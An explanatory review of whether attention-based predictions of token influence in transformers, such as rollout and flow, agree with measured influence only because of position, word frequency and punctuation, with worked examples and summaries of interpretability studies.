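# Do position and other simple cues explain why predicted and measured token influence agree in transformers?

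## What is predicted, what is measured, and what counts as agreement?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token influence is how much these probabilities change when one input token changes. It is useful for debugging and auditing. For example, when a model answers a question from a retrieved document, token influence indicates which facts in the document the answer depended on. Measuring influence directly can take a separate run of the model for every token, so researchers have looked for theories that predict it from what a single run already produces, especially the attention weights, which govern how information moves between tokens. They test a theory by comparing its predictions with measured influence.

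Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured influence in ten pretrained models and found that tokens near the start of a text (primacy) and near its end (recency) often count for more than tokens in the middle. Many of the predictions also vary with position, so they will usually correlate with measured influence even if the theory behind them captures nothing else about the model. How much this matters in a given paper depends on what the theory predicts, how the experimenters measured influence, and which number they report as agreement.

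### One short prompt

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used the prompt "the key to the cabinets", which a competent model continues with "is" rather than "are". Going by grammar, the tokens that ought to matter are the singular "key", which calls for "is", and the plural "cabinets", which pulls towards "are". Whether they matter in the same way inside a particular model has to be measured. The crude rule "later tokens matter more" ranks "cabinets" first and "key" fourth out of five.

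A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention updates the list at each position, called its state, with a weighted mixture of information from different positions. The attention weights are never negative and sum to one for each position being updated. In models that generate text, a causal mask limits the mixture to information from the token itself and earlier tokens. Each layer adds its update to the existing state, which a residual connection carries past the layer unchanged. The model predicts the next word from the state at the last position, so "key" can affect the verb only if its information reaches the position of "cabinets".

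### Measuring influence

The cheapest measurement is the gradient norm. Write eⱼ for the embedding of token j and y for the next token that the model predicts from the text x. Then

gⱼ(x) = ‖ ∂P(y | x) / ∂eⱼ ‖₂

is the sensitivity of the predicted probability to small changes in that embedding. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the same construction with other outputs, such as the raw score (the logit) of a chosen word, and prove that the norm equals the largest shift a tiny nudge of fixed size can cause. A single backward pass through the network yields the value for every token at once.

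A gradient measures the effect of very small changes to the input, but replacing one word with another is a large change. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, illustrate the problem with the function log(1 + eᵘ), which is almost flat for very negative u. At u = −8 its slope is about 0.0003, yet increasing u by 10 raises its value from nearly zero to about 2.1. A token in such a flat region has almost no gradient but may still decide the output. The gradient norm also measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, and there may be no actual word in that direction. Still, gradients do find tokens that matter. When Liu and colleagues erased the tokens with the largest gradient norms from passages given to Llama 3.2 1B, their summary score for the fall in the correct word's log-probability was −1.30, compared with −0.26 when they erased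 tokens at random.

Blank-out replaces the small nudge with a removal. The experimenter sets the embedding of token j to zero, leaves the positions and the mask as they were, and records how far the logit z of the originally predicted word moves:

bⱼ(x) = | z(x) − z(x with eⱼ = 0) |

This takes one forward run per token. Its weakness is that a row of zeros is itself a strange input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next token never learned to treat a zero embedding as missing information. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) reports one effect in sentiment classifiers, where zeroing assigned high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested several kinds of corruption on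 Gemma-2b, counting a corrupted sentence as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version, a marker for an unknown word made at least 97% of sentences abnormal, and switching off attention to the chosen tokens made 63% to 81% abnormal. For a version fine-tuned on the task, no method made more than 2.3% abnormal. They corrupted a batch of important tokens at once, which is harsher than blanking one, but their results show that the same operation can be disruptive for one version of a model and harmless for another.

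Replacement avoids the strange input by putting an ordinary token u in the place of token j:

rⱼ(x) = average over u of | m(x) − m(x with token j replaced by u) |

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) uses the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of a fixed wrong one as m, the output of interest. It replaces each token with another of the same class and averages over two random replacements. The result depends on the substitute because replacement measures the difference between two words, which is not quite the contribution of one. In the cabinet prompt, replacing "key" with "lock" leaves the verb singular and may register hardly any influence, while replacing it with "keys" should make the verb plural.

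Blank-out and replacement can also make two tokens look unimportant when they carry the same information, because changing either one alone may leave the output unchanged.

### Predicting influence from attention

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, treats each layer as a rule for mixing tokens. Let A be the matrix of attention weights in one layer, usually averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position that it reads from. Let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every token where it is and so stands for the residual connection. With w as the share of the mixture that goes to attention, a layer becomes

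R = (1 − w)I + wA

and rollout is the product of these matrices over all layers, with the last layer on the left. The bottom row of the product holds the predicted influence of every input token on the final position.

A case with three tokens and two layers is small enough to do by hand. Suppose both layers have the same attention weights, and set w to one half:

```
A =  1.0  0    0        R =  1.0  0    0
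     0.6  0.4  0             0.3  0.7  0
     0.2  0.6  0.2           0.1  0.3  0.6
```

The zeros above the diagonal come from the causal mask. Information from token 1 can reach position 3 along three routes. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 3 in the second, with weight 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10. It can pass through position 2, with weight 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there, with weight 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Rollout adds these weights to predict an influence of 0.25 for token 1. Token 2 has two routes, which total 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39, and token 3 has one, with weight 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The three predictions sum to one.

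The same attention weights give very different predictions when w changes:

| Attention share w | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no residual connection) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

The ranking runs from earliest to latest (primacy) when w = 1 and from latest to earliest (recency) when w = 0.1, even though w carries no information about the words. Abnar and Zuidema fixed w at 0.5, whereas Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate it separately for each layer from the relative sizes of the residual state and the attention update.

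Rollout also leaves out much of the model. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observe that it gives the same result whichever output is being explained, and that it cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. In the cabinet prompt, it would give "key" the same score whether the output being explained was "is" or "are", and the score for "cabinets" would not show that this word supports "are" rather than "is".

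Abnar and Zuidema's alternative, attention flow, uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. The predicted influence of a token is the largest amount that could flow from it to the output without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A route can therefore carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route. In the example with w = 0.5, the first token can send 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 along its three routes, and the other two tokens can send 0.6 each. Flow thus spreads credit more evenly than rollout does. It also takes a lot of computation, which Abnar and Zuidema estimate grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

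### Scoring the agreement

Most papers on single prompts report a Spearman correlation. It replaces both sets of scores by their ranks and asks how well the ranks match. For n tokens without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of token j. Identical orders give 1, and reversed orders give −1. Suppose the measured influences in "the key to the cabinets" were 0.02, 0.40, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.30. From smallest to largest, their ranks are 1, 5, 3, 2 and 4. The rule "later tokens matter more" predicts ranks 1 to 5. The squared differences sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. A rule that misplaces "key" badly still earns a positive score, mostly because it ranks "cabinets" high and the first "the" low.

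This calculation uses only the order of the predicted scores, not their sizes. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves their ranks, and therefore ρ, unchanged. The positional rule scores 0.30 whether it assigns the five tokens 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000. An elaborate theory whose predictions always rise towards the end of the text therefore has exactly the same Spearman correlation as the token number. Pearson's correlation, which does use the sizes, can differ between the two.

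Chance and measurement noise also limit what a single correlation can show. Jin and colleagues score twelve tokens per prompt. Random orderings of twelve tokens produce correlations that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.30, so experimenters average over many prompts. In Jin and colleagues' data, measurements from two different random replacements of the same tokens correlate at only 0.59 to 0.71. By a rule they describe as heuristic, this puts the best attainable correlation with the average of two replacements at about 0.86 to 0.91.

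Where influence forms a curve over positions, researchers use the Wasserstein distance instead. It treats each curve as a pile of sand of total mass one and gives the least work needed to turn one pile into the other: the amount moved times the distance moved, as a fraction of the length of the text. If F(k) is the mass on the first k positions, then

W = (1/(n − 1)) Σₖ | F_predicted(k) − F_measured(k) |

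with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1. All the mass on the first token against all of it on the last gives 1, and all the mass on the first token against an even spread gives 0.5. For a sense of scale, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared gradient norms with blank-out in ten models and found average curves 0.03 to 0.10 apart, with a mean of 0.06. A theory that comes within that range of either measurement is doing about as well as the other measurement would.

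Spearman correlation and Wasserstein distance can disagree widely. The curves (0.01, 0.02, 0.97) and (0.32, 0.33, 0.35) have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Wasserstein distance of 0.465. Conversely, swapping the influence of neighbouring tokens, pair by pair, in a 256-token text hardly changes the Wasserstein distance, because no mass moves further than one place. Herasimchyk and colleagues caution that a small distance does not guarantee that two curves match point by point.

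### The first tests of rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with six layers and eight attention heads, to decide whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. They measured influence by gradients and by what they called blank-out. Their version put a marker for an unknown word in place of each token and recorded the change in the probability of the right class, so in the terms used above it was a replacement. The mean Spearman correlations over 2,000 test sentences were as follows:

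| Prediction | Unknown-word test, layer 1 | Unknown-word test, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow clearly beat raw attention at the last layer, which is the comparison their paper emphasizes. But raw attention in the first layer, which involves no propagation, reaches 0.69 and 0.53, nearly as high as full rollout. The last-layer advantage of rollout and flow almost vanishes on a second model, DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlations with gradients are 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

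Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout and flow only with raw attention, as Chefer and colleagues remarked, and ran no positional baseline. Such a baseline would have been informative, because each sentence in the verb task stops just before the verb, and a token's distance from that point is an obvious one to try. Neither model had a causal mask, which removed one source of position effects. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in decoders, which do have this mask, rollout and flow "will be biased" toward the initial tokens, and they advised normalising for the number of tokens each position can see. The bias they expected is related to the number of paths from an early token to the output. Most of the language models to which researchers now apply rollout are decoders.

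Later results suggest that the figure of 0.71 does not generalize well. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several attribution methods with leave-one-out, the change in output when one token is hidden from the model's attention. It used BERT, another model without a causal mask, on two sets of film reviews. Rollout correlated with leave-one-out at 0.08 and 0.04. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, correlated at −0.05 and 0.00. The best method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes the output score backwards through the network, reached 0.52 on the shorter reviews and 0.26 on the longer ones.

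These are Pearson correlations, and leave-one-out scores can be negative here while rollout scores cannot, so part of the gap from 0.71 comes from how the scores are defined and compared. But Abnar and Zuidema's sentiment result, a Spearman correlation of 0.13, is much closer to You and colleagues' numbers than to 0.71. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. On the shorter reviews, a rival variant of relevance propagation had a correlation of only 0.22 with leave-one-out, yet it scored slightly higher than the method with the 0.52 correlation when tokens were removed cumulatively in order of importance.

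### Average profile and within-prompt ranking

The studies described so far aim at two different targets. Herasimchyk and colleagues want the influence profile, which is influence as a function of position averaged over many texts:

q(j) = mean of gⱼ(x) over texts / sum of these means over all positions

They average across 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens each. Position 40 may hold a noun in one prompt and a comma in the next, so averaging removes most of the effect of individual words. Abnar and Zuidema, like Jin and colleagues, want to rank the tokens within a single prompt by how much each mattered for a given output, so they need to keep that effect.

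A theory can succeed completely on either target and fail on the other. Take two prompts of four tokens each, with these invented influences:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Prompt B | 7 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Measured influence, averaged over the two prompts, rises steadily with position, so the rule "later tokens matter more" orders the averaged profile perfectly. Within each prompt, however, the rule's Spearman correlation with measured influence is exactly zero. Now take a theory that gives the tokens of prompt A the scores 2, 4, 1, 3 and those of prompt B the scores 3, 1, 4, 2. It ranks every token correctly in both prompts, but its scores average 2.5 at every position, so it predicts a flat profile where the measured one rises.

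Real data are less extreme, but the arithmetic is the same. A token's influence in a given prompt is the average for its position plus a deviation that depends on the text. Averaging over texts cancels the deviations and leaves the positional profile. Within one prompt the deviations remain, and if they are large, even a perfectly known profile is a poor guide to how the tokens rank by influence. Position can also account for much of a within-prompt correlation, so some analysts report a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for position.

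For models that encode position as a fixed penalty on distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the words out of the calculation and average w over the corpus. The resulting rollout predicts the same influences for every prompt of a given length, so it is suitable for predicting a profile but can't distinguish "key" from any other word in second place. In Jin and colleagues' prompts, the relevant words can appear almost anywhere. Across their nine test sets, the correlation between closeness to the output and measured influence is between −0.19 and 0.12, so a prediction based on position alone would have almost no advantage there.

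## How well do position, word frequency and punctuation predict measured influence on their own?

The simplest predictors of token influence need only the text, or the text and a word count from a large corpus. For a prompt of n tokens, write f(xⱼ) for the frequency of token j in that corpus. Four rules are then easy to compute:

| Predictor | Score for token j | Spearman correlation in "the key to the cabinets" |
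|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the output | 1/(n − j + 1) | 0.30 |
| Closeness to the start | 1/j | −0.30 |
| Rarity | −log f(xⱼ) | 0.87 |
| Punctuation flag | 1 for a punctuation mark, 0 otherwise | undefined |

The last column illustrates the calculation using the invented influences from the earlier worked example, so it is not evidence about real models. Rarity scores well there because the frequent words "the" and "to" happen to have little influence. The punctuation flag has no score because none of the five tokens is punctuation, so they all tie.

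Ties also limit the punctuation flag in longer texts. If punctuation makes up a share p of the tokens, the flag's Spearman correlation with measured influence cannot exceed about √(3p(1 − p)), even when every punctuation mark has more influence than every other token. For p = 0.1, the maximum is 0.52. A flag that identifies the most influential tokens perfectly can therefore have a lower correlation than a mediocre rule that ranks all the tokens.

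### Distance to the output

Distance has the most direct evidence. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) is a gradient study of Pythia, a family of open research models, and of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. It tracks the median sensitivity of the next-token prediction to an input token r places back, relative to the sensitivity at r = 0. The formula

G(r) ≈ γ + β(r + 1)⁻ᵖ

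describes this curve much better than an exponential does. Here γ is a constant floor, β sets the height of the part that decays, and p is between 0.7 and 0.9, typically above 0.8. With p = 1 and no floor, the formula would be the first rule in the table.

An exponential loses a fixed fraction of its value with every token, whereas a power law loses roughly a fixed fraction each time the distance doubles. With p = 0.85 and no floor, influence under the power law falls to 13% of its distance-0 value at distance 10, 2% at distance 100 and 0.3% at distance 1,000. An exponential that also reached 13% at distance 10 would fall to about a billionth at distance 100.

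A Spearman correlation can't detect this difference, since both curves rank the tokens identically. But the shape matters because distance should be most useful as a predictor near the output, where the curve is steep. Between distances 100 and 110 the curve falls by only 8%, so a small difference between two words is enough to reverse their order. Distance should therefore separate the last few tokens from the earlier ones but hardly order the earlier ones. This fits the near-zero correlations with closeness in the retrieval prompts of Jin and colleagues.

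Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found an even slower decay. They took the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next word in 16 transformers, on 100 documents of up to 2,048 tokens. Influence again followed a power law, with an exponent of about one half to two thirds, and decayed more slowly in larger models. Tokens more than 512 places back each had little influence, but there were so many that together they contributed between a fifth and a third of the total. The Pythia and Qwen study may have found higher exponents because its fit included the floor γ, which absorbs part of the long tail and leaves a steeper curve for the power law to fit.

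Distance also predicts measured influence between larger pieces of text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that suppressed one step of a model's written reasoning and measured how much its predictions changed in later steps. For neighbouring steps, the change exceeded a small threshold (0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) in more than 91% of cases. For steps at least 11 places apart, it exceeded the threshold in only 17% to 26% of cases, depending on the model version.

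Influence may fall with distance only because nearby words are often the relevant ones in ordinary prose, so these results don't yet show that the model favours recent positions as such. Shuffling the tokens is one way to check. In the Pythia and Qwen study, the power law still held after the tokens were shuffled, even though the model's predictions became poor, and it was absent from models with random weights. The models therefore seem to have learned the decay, but it does not require coherent input.

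*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) seems at first to contradict the result for random weights. Xiang gave each model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written continuation, and measured how far apart the model's internal states were after t tokens of it. In trained networks, the gap shrank roughly as a power of t, with an exponent of 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. The gap also shrank in untrained networks, but more slowly, with an exponent of 0.2 to 0.5.

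Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can see, so each token gets about a hundredth of the attention in a text of 100 tokens and about a thousandth in a text of 1,000. The share that goes to a fixed prompt therefore falls as the text grows, which is the decay in Xiang's experiment. But at any given text length, near and far tokens get almost the same share, so there is no decay with distance. The gradient study is the better guide for a positional baseline, which has to predict how influence differs between tokens in the same text.

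### Position with the words held constant

Shuffling destroys grammar, but in unshuffled text some words turn up more often in certain places, such as the beginning of a sentence. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, removed this problem by sliding a ten-word window along a text, one word at a time, and giving the model each window as a separate prompt. With a three-word window, "the key to the cabinets" would become "the key to", "key to the" and "to the cabinets", so "to" would come third, then second, then first. They dropped the words near the ends of the text that did not pass through all ten positions. Each position then held exactly the same set of words, so any difference between the positions' averages had to come from position.

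They used layer conductance to score the words. Like integrated gradients, this method moves from an empty input to the real one. It calculates how much of the resulting change in the next token's logit passes through the state at each position in a chosen layer. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts.

The last two of the ten words received about 30% to 40% of the total in the early layers, compared with the 20% expected if position made no difference. Their share rose with depth in every model, and in the final layer the last word received almost all of the total. The first two words received more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but their share was consistently low in Phi-2. Primacy was generally weaker than recency and declined with depth. Rahimi and colleagues repeated the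 analysis on the two stories with windows of 50 words and found the same pattern, with a deeper trough in the middle.

Conductance in a late layer is assigned to the position whose state holds the information at that point, even if the information came from a much earlier word. Since the model predicts from the last position, the information it uses must reach that position by the final layer. The rise of recency with depth may therefore reflect where information is held rather than which words it came from. Conductance in the early layers is closer to token influence as defined here, and it shows a clear but moderate recency effect, with the last two words having one and a half to two times an even share.

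Rahimi and colleagues also scrambled the words of one story. At every layer, the average profiles from the natural and scrambled texts had a mean correlation above 0.99. This is good evidence that the average profile comes from the model rather than the text. However, each profile has only ten points, and one tall peak at the end of both is enough to push their Pearson correlation close to 1. The correlation also doesn't measure how well position would rank the ten words in any single window.

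Their results by word class suggest one reason why position alone might rank words badly. Function words, such as determiners and prepositions, had a stronger recency effect than content words, such as nouns and verbs, in most layers. Content words had a stronger primacy effect. Both differences held in all four models, but with 50-word windows they appeared only in the early layers. Position thus matters more for some kinds of word than for others, and a rule that gives every word at distance 3 the same score cannot account for this.

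The two peaks also appear in much longer contexts. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) compared the words that matter for next-word prediction with those that matter for predicting a reader's brain activity. They tested five models with one to two billion parameters on contexts of at least 640 words from a Harry Potter chapter. For next-word prediction, integrated gradients had sharp peaks at both ends of the context. One of the five models was Mamba, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. Maiorca and colleagues also found the slow power-law decay in Mamba and in RWKV, another design without attention. A positional pattern in measured influence therefore does not by itself show that attention produced it.

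### Association between words

In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) compared a context word's position with its relation to the next word as predictors of its importance in OPT-125M, a small decoder. They split the model's output scores into one contribution from each context word and a remainder from the network's bias terms. To measure a word's importance, they subtracted its contribution and recorded how far the log-probability of the next word fell. This calculation keeps the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any change in attention that would occur if the word were really missing.

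They then tried to predict importance with a regression. It started with three baseline predictors: the number of words in the context, the distance between the two words, and the log-probability of the predicted word. To these they added two versions of pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would suggest:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

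One version counted adjacent pairs and the other counted words that share a document. "Wedding" and "groom", for example, have a strong association. The last two predictors recorded whether the words were grammatically linked and whether they belonged to expressions for the same person or thing. Oh and Schuler scaled the predictors so that their coefficients are comparable:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Improvement in fit (log-likelihood) |
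|---|---|---|
| Words in the context | 0.034 | baseline |
| Distance | 1.126 | baseline |
| Log-probability of the predicted word | −0.083 | baseline |
| PMI, adjacent pairs | 1.220 | 6,151 |
| PMI, same document | 1.286 | 3,195 |
| Grammatical dependency | 1.055 | 1,982 |
| Same person or thing | 0.123 | 26 |

Word association improved the fit most. Distance also has a large positive coefficient, so more distant words appear to be more important. This is probably because Oh and Schuler used only the most important context word for each predicted word, which kept the regression manageable and gave 162,882 pairs. A nearby word can rank first with a modest contribution, but a distant word ranks first only if it contributes more than all the nearby ones, so its contribution tends to be large. Importance can therefore rise with distance among these top-ranked words even if it falls with distance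 among words in general. The regression shows that models can make heavy use of a word far back in the text, but not how well distance would rank all the words of a prompt.

The regression also had no separate term for word frequency. The frequencies of the two words enter only through the denominator of the PMI formula, where they are mixed with the words' association, so we don't know how much frequency would explain in addition to association.

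Oh and Schuler's follow-up suggests another simple predictor: whether the predicted word has already occurred. When a singular proper noun referred back to something in the text, the most important context word belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing 61% of the time. The most recent word with the same part of speech did so only 23% of the time. Oh and Schuler attribute this to names that the text repeats verbatim. For personal pronouns, which rarely repeat a name, the part-of-speech rule did better, at 37% against 27%. Unlike the four rules in the first table, repetition and PMI depend on the word being predicted, but neither requires access to the model's internals.

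### Frequency and kind of word

The broadest test of word properties, by Maiorca and colleagues, has attention as its target rather than influence. They calculated how much attention each token receives from all later positions, averaged over the heads, and combined the results of 67 models into a consensus for each document. They then tried to predict the consensus from the text alone, in 550 documents of English prose, using five groups of properties:

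- position in the document;
- surface form, which covers length, capitals, punctuation and sentence edges;
- frequency, in the document collection and in general;
- predictability of the word and the one after it;
- grammatical role.

All five groups of properties together reached a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the consensus, while a single model's attention had a correlation of 0.88 with the consensus of the other models. Grammatical role was the best single group, followed by surface form, predictability and frequency. Leaving out frequency or surface form barely weakened the combined prediction, so most of what these two contribute must overlap with the other groups. Position inevitably predicted nothing, because Maiorca and colleagues had subtracted the average attention at each of 50 relative positions before fitting the regression.

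In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attention that a token receives had a correlation of 0.534 with its gradient-based influence, again after removing position. This does not establish that word properties predict influence, even though they had a correlation of 0.52 with attention. Given those two correlations, the correlation between word properties and influence could be anywhere from −0.44 to almost 1. Maiorca and colleagues also added up a token's influence on every later prediction, not just on the final output, so a word that affects only nearby predictions can score highly without affecting the final output.

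Influence in four Mamba models correlated with the attention consensus at 0.42 to 0.47, not far below the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B in the same comparison. Mamba has no attention, so some of this agreement must come from which tokens are useful for predicting the text, whatever mechanism a model uses. Word frequency may contribute, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

Studies that compare kinds of word give mixed support to the rule that rarer words matter more. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) reports that content words had more influence than function words and punctuation in a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters, with a gap of 15% to 20% between content and function words. This fits the rule, since function words are mostly very common, but Mamba is not a transformer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based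 Intervention* (2026) describes a fill-in-the-blank test on a transformer, OPT-1.3B, that replaced either the prepositions or an equal number of random content words. Replacing the content words did more damage at the shortest distance, but from a distance of 30 onward, replacing the prepositions consistently did more, by 0.013 to 0.030, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

These are comparisons between groups of words. To evaluate the rarity rule, we would need its rank correlation with measured influence over all the tokens of a transformer's prompt, which none of them gives.

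### Punctuation and attention sinks

Transformers often direct a large share of their attention to a few tokens that have little meaning of their own, called attention sinks. The first token of the text is the usual example, and punctuation marks can also act as sinks. If attention were the same as influence, whether a token is punctuation would strongly predict its influence.

A token's influence depends on more than its attention weight, because the head multiplies that weight by a value vector computed from the token's state, and the length of this vector varies. A sink with an attention weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes an update of length 0.06. An ordinary word with a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.20, more than three times as much. When Maiorca and colleagues weighted attention by the length of what each head writes, its correlation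 with influence in Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 0.534 to 0.635.

Xiang also concludes that attention weights are a poor guide to how information flows, since sinks attract weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. In the smallest Pythia model that Xiang followed through training, the prompt began to fade between steps 128 and 512. The first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention at step 1,000, so sinks cannot have started the fading.

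However, a token with a short value vector can still have a large measured influence. Attention weights must sum to one, so if blanking a sink lowers the attention it receives, other tokens receive more and contribute more. Blank-out may then measure a large effect for a token that contributed almost nothing itself. Whether punctuation appears influential can therefore depend on the measurement method.

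*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* found that replacing punctuation did little damage (0.009), less than replacing articles (0.022) or prepositions (0.028). The damage was nearly the same at all distances. These figures are for whole classes of token, so they may partly reflect the number of tokens replaced in each class.

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on the internal states of punctuation tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown to short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the states of selected tokens to zero at the output of one layer. They counted punctuation as necessary in a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed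 the full stops and the question mark, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed everything else.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 result may partly reflect position, because the question comes at the end of the prompt, which makes the question mark the token nearest the output. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and the last five layers, but in late layers one would expect the same of any final token. The full stops, which are spread through the prompt, were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

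Zeroing a state in the middle of the network also removes everything its position has collected from other tokens. A full stop may store a summary of its sentence, in which case the influence came from the words of the sentence. The experiment shows that some models store information at punctuation marks, but not how much the output would change if the mark itself were different.

### Boundaries between texts

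Breaks in the text can affect measured influence even when nothing marks them. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents into 2,048-token sequences, with no separators. Chowdhury then measured gradients in Qwen2-0.5B over 200 of these sequences, once with random weights and once after pretraining. Both versions had high influence at the two ends of the sequence, as large pretrained models often do. Only the pretrained version also had sharp spikes at the joins, every 300 tokens.

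A flag for the beginning of each excerpt would predict these spikes, but a distance rule or a punctuation flag would not. The excerpt flag is just as easy to compute when the boundaries are known. Chowdhury attributes the spikes to the model having learned to detect breaks in content. Alternatively, more surprising tokens may have more influence, and the tokens after a break are hard to predict from the ones before it.

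The spikes appear in the average only because Chowdhury placed the joins at the same positions in every sequence. In ordinary text, sentences and sections begin at different positions from one text to the next, so a boundary rule could help with the within-prompt ranking while adding almost nothing to the influence profile.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here tests whether an attention-propagation theory predicts influence better than word frequency or punctuation does. Jin and colleagues compared their theory with token distance, rollout and flow. The related paper *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias* (Herasimchyk and colleagues, 2026) compares its influence profiles with those of attention-only theory.

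How well simple cues predict influence on their own matters little for average influence profiles, but it could matter a great deal for within-prompt rankings. Simple word properties predict a good part of where attention goes, so they could account for some of the correlation between measured influence and the predictions of a theory built on attention weights. Comparing the theory with both baselines would take little work, because the baselines can be scored against influence measurements that the experimenters already have.

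## Why do predictions that add up attention paths end up following position?

In decoders, rollout and flow both tend to rank early tokens above late ones, even though neither takes a token's position as an input. The main cause is the causal mask, which lets information move only forward through the text. A token near the start therefore has many more routes to the output than one near the end, and a method that adds up routes gives the early token credit for all of them.

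### Counting the routes

A route starts at the token's own position s, below the first layer, and ends at the output position t, above the last. In each layer it either stays where it is or moves to a later position. Over L layers it has to cover t − s places, and each way of dividing these places among the layers is a different route. The number of routes is therefore

N(s, t) = C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1)

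where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three layers and a source two places before the output, this gives C(4, 2) = 6. If the source is position 1 and the output is position 3, the routes are:

```
1 → 1 → 1 → 3        1 → 2 → 2 → 3
1 → 1 → 2 → 3        1 → 2 → 3 → 3
1 → 1 → 3 → 3        1 → 3 → 3 → 3
```

The token at the output position has only one route, which stays at that position in every layer. For a model with 28 layers, Jin and colleagues calculate that the previous token has 28 routes and a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷.

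Most of these routes are weak, because each jump multiplies the route's weight by a small number, but there can be enough of them to make up for it. As a rough illustration, suppose a step along the residual connection has a weight of 1 and a jump to any later token has a weight of 0.01. Over 28 layers, the routes from a token 100 places back add up to about 135. Only 0.28 of this comes from routes that jump straight to the output, and the rest comes from routes through tokens in between. Suppose also that the output position attends to the previous token with a weight of 0.3 in every layer, which is 30 times the weight of the other jumps. There are no tokens between these two, so the previous token's total is only 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The distant token's total is about 16 times as high, even though every later position attends to it with a weight of only 0.01.

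Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the indirect routes between two tokens the "runway". The attention weight between the two tokens controls only the direct route. The output position can't attend to the tokens in between without also receiving whatever information has already reached them.

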